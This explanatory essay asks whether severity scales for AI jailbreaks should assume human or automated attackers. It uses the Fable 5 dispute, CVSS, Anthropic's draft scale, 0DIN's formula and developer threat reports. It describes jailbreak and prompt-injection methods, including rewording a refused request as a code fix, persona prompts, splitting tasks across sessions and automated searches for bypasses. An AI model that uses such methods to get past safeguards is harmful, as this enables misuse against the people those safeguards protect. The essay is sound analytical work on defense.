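# Should severity ratings for AI model flaws assume human or automated attackers?

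## What a severity rating measures

When someone reports a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards, the developer has to decide how serious it is. A severity rating expresses that decision on a scale, such as 0 to 10 or Low to Critical. The rating helps determine who works on the flaw, how fast, and what anyone may publish about it. Security teams have rated flaws in ordinary software this way for nearly two decades, but the practice is new for AI models. Under several schemes, the rating depends partly on how much skill and effort an attacker needs, which has become harder to judge now that programs can do much of the searching that people used to do.

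### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about how severe a single flaw was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave only selected partners a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop ordinary users from using those skills.

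Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about another subject, and that they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new safeguard aimed at Amazon's technique.

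Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, was one of the few outsiders to have read Amazon's paper. She read it at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted ones, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and through several manual steps they turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

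Administration officials called the jailbreak a national security threat. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one official said that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the warning came from a highly credible partner and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

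The National Security Agency's opinion is harder to determine. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, the agency had formed its view of the model before Amazon's finding existed, and we can't infer from that view how it would have rated the finding.

Anthropic called the flaw a "narrow potential jailbreak" and later placed it in its "minor" category. Its main evidence came from rerunning the work on other models. Many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed anything, arguing that finding, fixing and testing are routine work for defenders. About 100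 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument, although Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the paper.

Anthropic had an interest in a low rating, and it chose the outside reader. Still, others can check the comparison with weaker models, and the letter's signatories named several of the same models from their own daily work. On the other side, Kahn (2026) notes in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same procedure to locate weak spots.

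Much of the disagreement came from the two sides measuring different things. The officials were considering what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was considering what this one technique gave an attacker that other tools did not. Anthropic's staff also told the administration, in mitigation, that the technique was relatively simple. That is reassuring only if attackers could get the same results elsewhere, because more people can use a simple technique, and it would score higher under a scheme that includes ease of attack.

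No agreed scale existed that could have settled how severe the flaw was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, still described the severity as contested two weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic conceded that developers had no common standard for which findings to treat as urgent and that governments had none for when to act. It then began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

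### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that lets a user get past its safeguards. Suppose a supermarket tells its recipe chatbot to discuss only cooking, and a customer gets a poem about football by asking for "a recipe in rhyme for winning the cup final". The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for football poems, and universal if the same rhyming trick works across a wide range of requests that the developer tried to block, such as questions about films, tax and holidays.

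In a prompt injection, the attacker turns the model against its user or operator by hiding instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a food blogger might hide a line in a page telling any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "parsnip", and a reader who asked only for a summary would get the extra word. Usage varies, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Distinguishing the terms helps when rating severity, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

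A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model, looks for forbidden kinds of request or answer, and blocks them. The Resilient Cyber piece describes how its author triggered one by accident while using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks. The classifier passed his question to an older model.

Misfires of that kind are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block many that are probably innocent. It calls these probably innocent requests a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets the model to answer requests the classifiers should have blocked, but only requests within that margin.

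It is not quite as clear as Anthropic suggests that the Amazon finding fits that description. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of intended behavior that classifies fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk. Exploit development is among the high-risk uses that Anthropic expects to block. Most of what Amazon reported is benign or low-risk by that list, but the exploit demonstration does not fit easily into either category. The case for calling the finding "minor" rests mostly on the fact that every weaker model could do the same.

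### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how serious a flaw is on a stated scale. Likelihood is the chance that somebody will use the flaw within a given period. Risk combines the two for a particular system, with its own data, users and permissions.

Software security has a separate score for likelihood, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. To illustrate risk, the Resilient Cyber piece compares the same jailbreak used against a customer service chatbot and against a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems. The two companies face very different problems.

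Nolan cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the technique from the Fable 5 episode. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was right, misuse was almost certain, but that would not change how much the technique unlocked.

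In practice, severity scales rarely exclude likelihood. CNAS proposes that the government judge jailbreaks on four axes: how many kinds of request the technique works for, whether it keeps working through long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. CNAS calls the last axis "diffusion" and counts it towards severity, though it is mostly about likelihood. A rater can judge how dangerous an output is by examining it, but to estimate how many people could reproduce the technique, the rater has to assume what skills and tools potential attackers have.

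### How CVSS scores a flaw

The usual severity scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A non-profit called FIRST maintains it, and the current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). An analyst scores a flaw by answering a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, which FIRST calls metrics. The base metrics cover the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' environments. Five of the base metrics concern how someone could exploit the flaw.

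| Base metric | What the analyst asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From how far away can the attacker reach the system? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Must the attacker get around built-in defenses? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements | Does the attack need particular deployment or running conditions? | None, Present |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High |
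| User Interaction | Must another person take part, and how actively? | None, Passive, Active |

Six more metrics measure impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the system stops working) as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other affected systems.

Even a severity rating partly reflects how likely an attack is. FIRST scores a flaw higher when attackers can reach it over a network, on the grounds that there are more potential attackers.

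Attack Complexity covers the measurable steps an attacker must take to get around defenses already built into the system, rather than how hard the attack is in the everyday sense. The rating is High if, for example, the attacker has to defeat a mechanism that shuffles the layout of a program's memory, or first has to steal a secret specific to each target. It is Low if the attacker needs no such steps and can expect the attack to work repeatedly. FIRST explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts that success may take. An attack that works only when two events inside the program happen in the right order may need many tries, and FIRST deals with that under Attack Requirements.

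A calculation turns the answers into a number. In version 3.1 each answer carried a fixed numerical value, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. Version 4.0 combines the base answers with two further groups of metrics, one for current threats and one for the user's own environment. Where nobody has filled those in, the calculation assumes the worst, including that attacks are already under way. The number then becomes a label. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the bands for version 3.x, and version 4.0 kept them:

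| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | None |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 9.0 to 10.0 | Critical |

The cut-offs matter because organizations attach deadlines to them, as US federal agencies did for years. The agencies also mistook base scores for a measure of risk. The security company Rapid7 (2023) points out that nobody should use a base score alone to measure risk. The Resilient Cyber piece cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random.

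In the CVSS specification, FIRST tells analysts to score every metric as if the attacker had "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability", and adds that they need not consider how anyone found it. For the base metrics, they should also assume that the attacker knows the target system well, including its general configuration and default defenses. A flaw that took an expert team a year to find therefore gets the same score as one that a program found overnight, if the two are otherwise alike.

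### What an "automated attacker" automates

People who argue about automated attackers can mean quite different things by the phrase.

In automated discovery, a program, often driven by an AI model, generates candidate attacks, tries them, and improves the ones that come closest to working. CNAS reports that new attack methods have made jailbreaks easier to find again, after a period in which defenders had made them harder to find.

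In automated exploitation, an attacker uses software to apply a technique that already works to many targets. For a jailbreak, the software could be a script that puts the same text before a thousand different requests. Computer worms have exploited software flaws this way for decades, and CVSS accounts for this kind of automation. Its threat metrics raise the score if tools that simplify the attack are available. An optional field, Automatable, records whether attackers could automate the attack across many targets, but it doesn't change the score.

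Software can also carry out the harm after the safeguards have failed. Kahn describes Mythos as able to find several vulnerabilities and chain them together without human direction, and the government's underlying worry was that it might run whole attacks by itself. Nothing in Moussouris's account suggests that Amazon's finding unlocked that ability, and Anthropic says that it did not. The work she describes was largely manual, so the episode that prompted the search for a common scale combined a mostly manual technique with a fear of the automated attacks that might follow.

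The dispute over severity ratings is mainly about automated discovery. Raters can record whether tools that automate exploitation are in circulation, and they can count automated harm as part of what the flaw lets an attacker do, but they have no agreed way to treat discovery. FIRST leaves discovery out of the score by assuming the attacker already has perfect knowledge. Anthropic's proposed criteria include it by scoring a jailbreak lower if obtaining the technique takes specialist knowledge, so raters have to decide whether a program could supply that knowledge instead.

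## Which attacker current rating schemes assume

FIRST states that CVSS scores assume an attacker who already knows everything about the flaw. The schemes written for AI models are less explicit, so readers have to infer the assumed attacker from how points are given and taken away. A jailbreak that works once in two hundred tries is tedious for a person typing prompts into a chat window, but a program can make all two hundred tries unattended. A scheme that takes points off for retries therefore implicitly assumes a human attacker.

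### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) and asked for criticism. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock hacking-related abilities, but not tricks that only make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

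| Axis | What the rater estimates | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that attackers couldn't already do | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
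| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily a threat actor can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

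The descriptions of low and high ease of weaponization come from the outline Anthropic published on June 30. In the July draft, Anthropic explains the same axis more generally, in terms of effort and skill.

The total determines one of five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and the other four use the CVSS labels, from Low to Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. If the axis scores are roughly logarithmic too, adding them corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them, since log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*. A rater who takes off a few points because an attack is laborious would then be dividing the estimated seriousness by a possibly large factor.

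If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the rater stops and records CJS-0, whereas a zero on any other axis adds nothing to the total. Based on Anthropic's tests on weaker models, the Amazon finding would probably have scored zero on capability gain, so the rater would never have considered how simple the technique was.

#### The attacker's existing tools

To score capability gain, the rater compares the jailbroken model with what attackers already have. Anthropic mentions vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and fuzzers (programs that feed software large amounts of odd input until something breaks). In the June outline it also counted weaker AI models. The attacker on this axis therefore has good tools, many of them automated.

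The comparison depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, the month it became public. The examples assume that no other tool can find it then, so the jailbreak counts as more severe. In another example, a jailbroken model does the same thing today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0.

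Unlike the CVSS base metrics, which describe properties of a flaw that don't change over time, a CJS level can fall while the jailbreak itself stays unchanged, if attackers' other options improve.

Anthropic assumes a more ordinary attacker when it discusses unreliable output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists fifty vulnerabilities and only three are real. Anthropic lowers the capability gain if telling good output from bad takes expertise, because the attacker then has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. That is fair if a person has to read all fifty. But some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, and false alarms would hinder an attacker less if a program did the checking. The draft contains no instruction on whether raters should assume the attacker has such a program.

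Breadth raises fewer problems of this kind, because a rater can test a technique on a range of tasks and count where it works without deciding who will use it. Anthropic counts breadth because a technique that generalizes lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale, and because harm that takes several steps is easier to cause if one technique covers more of those steps.

#### Two readings of "human effort"

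To rate ease of weaponization, the rater assumes that the attacker already has what Anthropic calls the "recipe" for the jailbreak, and estimates how much work remains. The relevant expertise is skill with language models. Hacking skill belongs under capability gain, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other. For example, a technique that only an experienced prompter can use, but that produces expert-level exploits, would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

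Anthropic's summary of the axis refers to "human effort", which could mean either the effort of carrying out the attack by hand or the effort left for a person after software has done whatever it can. Suppose a jailbreak needs two hundred rewordings before one works. A person working by hand might spend an afternoon on it. If a program rewords and resubmits the request, the person only has to start the program, and the same jailbreak should score high.

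The June wording suggests a human attacker working by hand. Anthropic wrote that a jailbreak involving a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries would score low. A program can retry easily, so lowering the score for retries would make little sense if the attacker were expected to have one. In FIRST's CVSS, by contrast, neither the time spent nor the number of attempts affects Attack Complexity.

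The July text is less clear about which attacker it assumes. Anthropic gives higher scores where "the model does more of the work", which is a kind of automation, but that model is the one under attack. Anthropic doesn't mention an attacker who uses a second model to write the prompts. The axis would then measure a skill with language models that the second model supplies and the person behind the attack no longer needs.

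Besides taking patience, retries increase an attacker's risk of getting caught, which is another reason to count them. Anthropic monitors use of its models for patterns of misuse, so each failed attempt gives it another chance to notice the attacker. This applies to programs as much as to people, and perhaps more, since programs tend to make more attempts. But Anthropic defines the axis by effort and skill, so a rater would have to stretch the definition to include the risk of getting caught.

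#### Specialist work and secrecy

Discoverability covers the stage before the attacker has the technique. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the scale places techniques that someone could find with standard red-team effort between public techniques and those that need specialist work. A red team is a group that attacks a system to test it.

"Months of specialist work" measures human labor. It is a natural measure to use because the rater often knows little about how hard a technique is to find beyond how long the reporter took. But that time reflects one search by one person or team, with their own tools and luck. If the reporter spent three months, the rater knows that three months were enough, but a different searcher might have needed a day.

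"Standard red-team effort" is more flexible. If red teams routinely run automated searches, any flaw those searches find counts as findable with standard effort, and its score rises without anyone rewriting the rule. Whether this happens depends heavily on how raters interpret the word "standard".

Anthropic also gives zero for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so the score combines how secret a technique is with how hard it is to find. A jailbreak that anyone could find in ten minutes, but whose finder tells only the developer, would deserve both a full score for being easy to find and a zero for being confidential. The Amazon technique partly fits this description, since the researchers reported it privately and Anthropic's staff described it as relatively simple. The zero makes sense if the main danger is a leak, but much less sense if other people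 are searching too, because a reporter's silence doesn't stop them from finding the technique themselves.

The published examples don't help much with these cases. Mitchell describes one from each end of the scale, and neither rating depends on the assumed attacker. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and nobody has to search for a prompt that is already public. A benign demonstration of SQL injection (a standard way of attacking databases) taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0, and it doesn't make anyone more capable. The assumption matters for jailbreaks in between, which are private, useful to an attacker and take a lot of work to find or use.

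The axes treat automation unevenly. Better tools for attackers can lower a jailbreak's score, because they raise the baseline against which capability gain is measured. Better tools for finding and operating jailbreaks should raise the score, but they won't if raters measure the effort of doing that work by hand. This unevenness is probably unintended, since Anthropic had good reasons for each axis separately.

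#### Raising the result

The draft does contain a way to correct a score that is too low. The total sets a floor, and whoever makes the final rating may go above it but not below. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for doing so:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
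- No mitigation is available in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse.

The list doesn't include cheap automated discovery, but it is open-ended, and a rater may also raise the level whenever the rubric seems to underestimate the real-world risk. A rater could therefore cite automation as a reason to raise the level.

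Because of the floor, a rater who assumes a human attacker can later raise the level, but one who assumes an automated attacker, and gives high scores for ease and discoverability, can't use discretion to lower it. A fresh assessment at a later date can still come out lower, as with Log4Shell. This may encourage raters to score for a human attacker and treat automation as a reason for an exception. If so, raters would consider automated attackers only when somebody thought to bring them up.

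### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope, and how easy they are to deploy.

Those three match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in CJS. Discoverability is missing from Ferreira's description, which is too brief to establish that the Forum dropped it. If the Forum did drop it, a rater would no longer have to guess how long a search takes or who is searching, and the proposal would resemble CVSS in that respect. The rater would still have to judge ease of deployment, and it would still be unclear whether retries count.

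### 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks of AI models, uses a scheme in which attacker effort doesn't appear. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which rates a jailbreak technique from 0 to 10 by this formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the technique affects, which 0DIN calls the blast radius. RT is retargetability, or how well the technique transfers from one forbidden subject to another. FD is fidelity, or how much of the prohibited content the model produces. The weights add to 1, so a technique that gets the maximum of 1 on every term scores 10.

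0DIN measures fidelity by running automated tests on the model's answer. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* lists seven tests, covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, misuse of gene editing, and copyright, including one for reproducing Harry Potter. Each scores the answer from 0 to 100. 0DIN added subjects because attackers reuse the same technique for different kinds of harm.

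Three invented jailbreaks show how the formula behaves. Each gets the model to produce 80 percent of what the tests look for.

| Invented jailbreak | BV | BM | RT | FD | JEF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every vendor's models and on any subject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| Works on every vendor's models, but on hardly more than one subject | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Works on any subject, but on few vendors' models | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.2 |

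These numbers would be the same whether an expert spent a year on the technique or a program found it overnight. The formula also has no term for reliability. Fidelity describes the content of an answer, so if a technique works once in five hundred attempts, its one good answer can get the same fidelity score as an answer from a technique that never fails. That is about right for an attacker who can discard 499 failures with almost no effort, but it exaggerates the danger from someone typing by hand.

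0DIN left effort out of JEF, which happens to suit automated attackers, for whom effort is little obstacle. This doesn't show that 0DIN set out to model them. JEF is close to CVSS in this respect.

Leaving effort out removes one source of argument, but the formula also omits two factors that matter more in some cases: how dangerous the content is, and whether an attacker could get it elsewhere. The third invented jailbreak could be a universal jailbreak of the most capable model in the world, and its narrow blast radius would still keep its score near 6. Under CJS the same jailbreak could be Critical, since no other model would offer the attacker as much. US officials had roughly this worry about Fable 5.

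### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

CJS and JEF are designed for jailbreaks, but the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security organization OWASP, covers a much wider range of problems, including manipulation of models, poisoning of their training data, and agents that act against their users' intentions. Resilient Cyber describes version 0.8 as a numerical system clearly inspired by CVSS, with a severity assessment, exploitability factors and an interactive calculator. The project began with agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) and has also drawn on SSVC, a method that produces a decision instead of a score.

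A CVSS-style system would account for the attacker under "Exploitability". If OWASP kept FIRST's approach, an AIVSS rater also assumes a fully informed attacker and ignores the effort of discovering the flaw. AIVSS's resemblance to CVSS makes this likely but not certain, because OWASP adapted the system for risks specific to AI.

A rating scheme for agents also has to account for autonomy, and it's easy to confuse the target's autonomy with the attacker's. Resilient Cyber argues that any jailbreak rating will eventually need to include which systems the jailbroken model can reach, what data it can see, and what it can do by itself, all of which describe the target. For example, the food blogger's hidden line about parsnips can at worst add a stray word if the reader's assistant only writes summaries, but a similar line might cause a large, unwanted order of parsnips if the assistant can also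 buy groceries. The harm is greater because the target is more autonomous, even though the attacker is still one human blogger.

Conversely, someone might use an elaborate automated search to find a jailbreak for a chatbot that can only talk. A rating scheme could therefore measure agents' autonomy in detail and still leave raters to guess whether the attacker works by hand.

### Bug bounties

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so their operators must decide which reports qualify. Under its published threshold, 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for submission if the model's answer scores at least 70 percent on the relevant test, and researchers can check their answers beforehand. How the researcher obtained the answer doesn't affect whether the report qualifies.

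Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a separate program on the bounty platform HackerOne for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

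Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave reports that the developers listen but dispute how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards, and don't guarantee to act on a finding. FAR.AI is a party to these disagreements, so developers might describe them differently.

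Disagreements about severity are hard to settle when a rating scheme doesn't specify the attacker. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that took three weeks to find. The developer can rate it low because few people would spend three weeks on it, and the researcher can answer that a program might find it in one night. Both may be right, and the scheme gives them no rule for choosing a rating.

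The developer usually decides the final rating and has an interest in keeping it low. Resilient Cyber warns that a framework maintained by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. It prefers that a body such as OWASP maintain the framework, and considers AIVSS the most natural home. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce developers' influence but not remove it. The move also wouldn't settle which attacker to assume unless the new owner specified one.

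The table sets out where each scheme counts effort, with CVSS and the four-axis proposal from CNAS for comparison.

| Scheme | Where attacker effort counts | Attacker this implies |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Steps needed to get around built-in defenses, but not discovery, time or number of attempts | Fully informed, and equally a person or a program |
| CNAS proposal | How many people can obtain or reproduce the technique | A population of people with varying skills |
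| CJS: capability gain | Comparison with existing tools, and expertise needed to sort the output | Someone with current, partly automated hacking tools who may still check results by hand |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | "Human effort", skill with language models and, in the June outline, retries | Most naturally a person writing prompts by hand |
| CJS: discoverability | Specialist work, red-team effort and confidentiality | A person or team, unless "standard" red-team effort includes automated search |
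| Frontier Model Forum proposal | Ease of deployment | Depends on whether retries count as effort |
| JEF | Nowhere | Anyone, with effort no obstacle |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Exploitability factors | Probably the informed attacker of CVSS |

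## The case for assuming a human attacker

There is a good case for rating a flaw by the effort a person needs to exploit it, as Anthropic's draft scale appears to do. People choose the targets, and in most of the misuse that developers have described, a person seems to have worked out how to get past the safeguards. Developers can watch for repeated attempts on the models they host and ban the accounts responsible. They also have too few staff to treat every report as urgent, and if they rate a flaw too high, legitimate users may lose access to the model.

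### Who attacks deployed models

A severity rating should help prevent harm, so it makes sense to base it on what human attackers do. If few of them would spend a week on a jailbreak, a jailbreak that takes a week is less urgent to fix than one that takes a minute.

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have caught. In its January 2025 report, Google described a "handful" of low-effort attempts to jailbreak its Gemini model, all with public prompts, according to Computer Weekly. In one, a hacking group added basic coding instructions to a public prompt. Gemini wrote the code, then refused when the group asked for it in another programming language. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused the model, and that attackers had failed to find novel techniques.

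iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes some attackers who, later in 2025, posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, which are hacking contests on deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

Attackers were still telling AI models simple lies in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group that told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, a technique Google considers simple. Google also wrote that attackers "have not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the most advanced models.

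The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers mostly hid what they were doing or went to a model with weaker safeguards.

| Attacker | How they tried to get around the safeguards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in northern Yemen working on guided rockets | Hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
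| An Iranian developer of spyware | Broke projects into harmless-looking web development tasks | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent with the smaller tasks |
| A researcher planning bird flu experiments | Connected from an unsupported country through a US server | Classifiers on the stronger models left the researcher with Anthropic's weakest ones |
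| A platform reselling access to virologists | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' models | Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days |

These methods take planning and some knowledge of the subject, but hardly any skill at jailbreaking. A rater who assumes a human attacker would already score them as easy, so assuming an automated one would change little. The assumption matters for laborious jailbreaks, but the threat reports contain very few of them. Attackers may be put off by the effort, or they may find that easier methods work well enough.

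Almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, but this adds little evidence that effort deters people. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, so attackers had little time to work on it.

Attackers sometimes put effort into jailbreaking. Gleave cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with troubleshooting weapons and designing explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Training takes human effort, but it also shows the main weakness of this argument, that one skilled person can do the hard part for everyone else.

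Software can spread attack techniques faster than a course can teach them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used hidden instructions to make an AI vendor's test system reveal its passwords and keys. The criminal then tried the same approach, with small changes, on about thirty AI companies in four days. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined Android malware containing a prompt that gives Gemini a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. Every infected phone can send that prompt, and the malware's operator doesn't need to know why it works.

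Supporters of rating by human effort can answer that the score should rise once a technique spreads, and CJS allows for this by giving public techniques the maximum discoverability score. But the developer has to set priorities before the technique spreads, when the score is still low. How serious this problem is depends on how often private techniques become public, and the threat reports contain little evidence on that.

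### Automated searches observed so far

Anthropic has described one case that comes close to automated discovery. An AI company that Anthropic doesn't name tried to extract Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. Anthropic restricts access to this text because competitors can use it to train their own models, a form of distillation. The company sent more than twelve thousand requests, each trying a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

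At a minute per request, a person would have needed two hundred hours to send the requests, so software almost certainly sent them. Anthropic doesn't say whether a model also wrote the techniques, or whether the company improved the ones that failed. The case falls outside CJS because the target was a trade secret, not help with a crime. But the procedure isn't limited to trade secrets, and someone could try it against the safeguards on dangerous requests.

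Other developers have reported attacks with the same goal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated their interactions with its models to extract protected reasoning. In February, Google (2026) said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups, but frequent extraction attempts by private companies. The clearest known case of mass testing against safeguards therefore comes from a company with a commercial motive and, presumably, a large budget. Criminals and spies may have different goals or resources.

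Attackers do have the skills to automate the search for jailbreaks, because they already run automated searches against other defenses. One Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it escaped detection. A group in China that included two undergraduates ran an automated loop that looked for flaws in network equipment, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. It found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Either group could presumably adapt its methods to search for jailbreaks.

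The human attacker to assume is someone who coordinates AI tools, rather than someone typing into a chat window. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, or how well attackers coordinate AI tools, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, rather than technical skill. In its September report, the company notes that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them, and that in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. This supports assuming that a person is in charge, but not that the person does the repetitive work.

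#### What threat reports miss

Neither the 832 accounts nor the September cases show how common any method is, because a developer can only report misuse that it detects. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and internal investigations. It says they are a subset of its bans, chosen because it had enough detail to analyze them. It describes the September cases as the most notable and novel it has found.

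The bias probably favors the human attacker. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak gets past the systems that would catch a clumsy one. Some activity is also hard for developers to see. The virology platform sent its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it. If someone used one company's model to write jailbreaks for another's, both companies might fail to recognize what was happening.

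Government bodies' published concerns are mostly about what could happen. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, write that risk teams at the UK and US government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. This is a reason to take severe jailbreaks seriously, but it gives raters no information about how attackers find them.

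How much we can infer from the lack of reported searches depends on where criminals would search. If they were often sending thousands of failed requests to Claude or Gemini, developers would probably have caught and described some of them, as Anthropic did with the twelve thousand. If they were searching on their own computers, the threat reports would look the same as they do now.

### Detection and account bans

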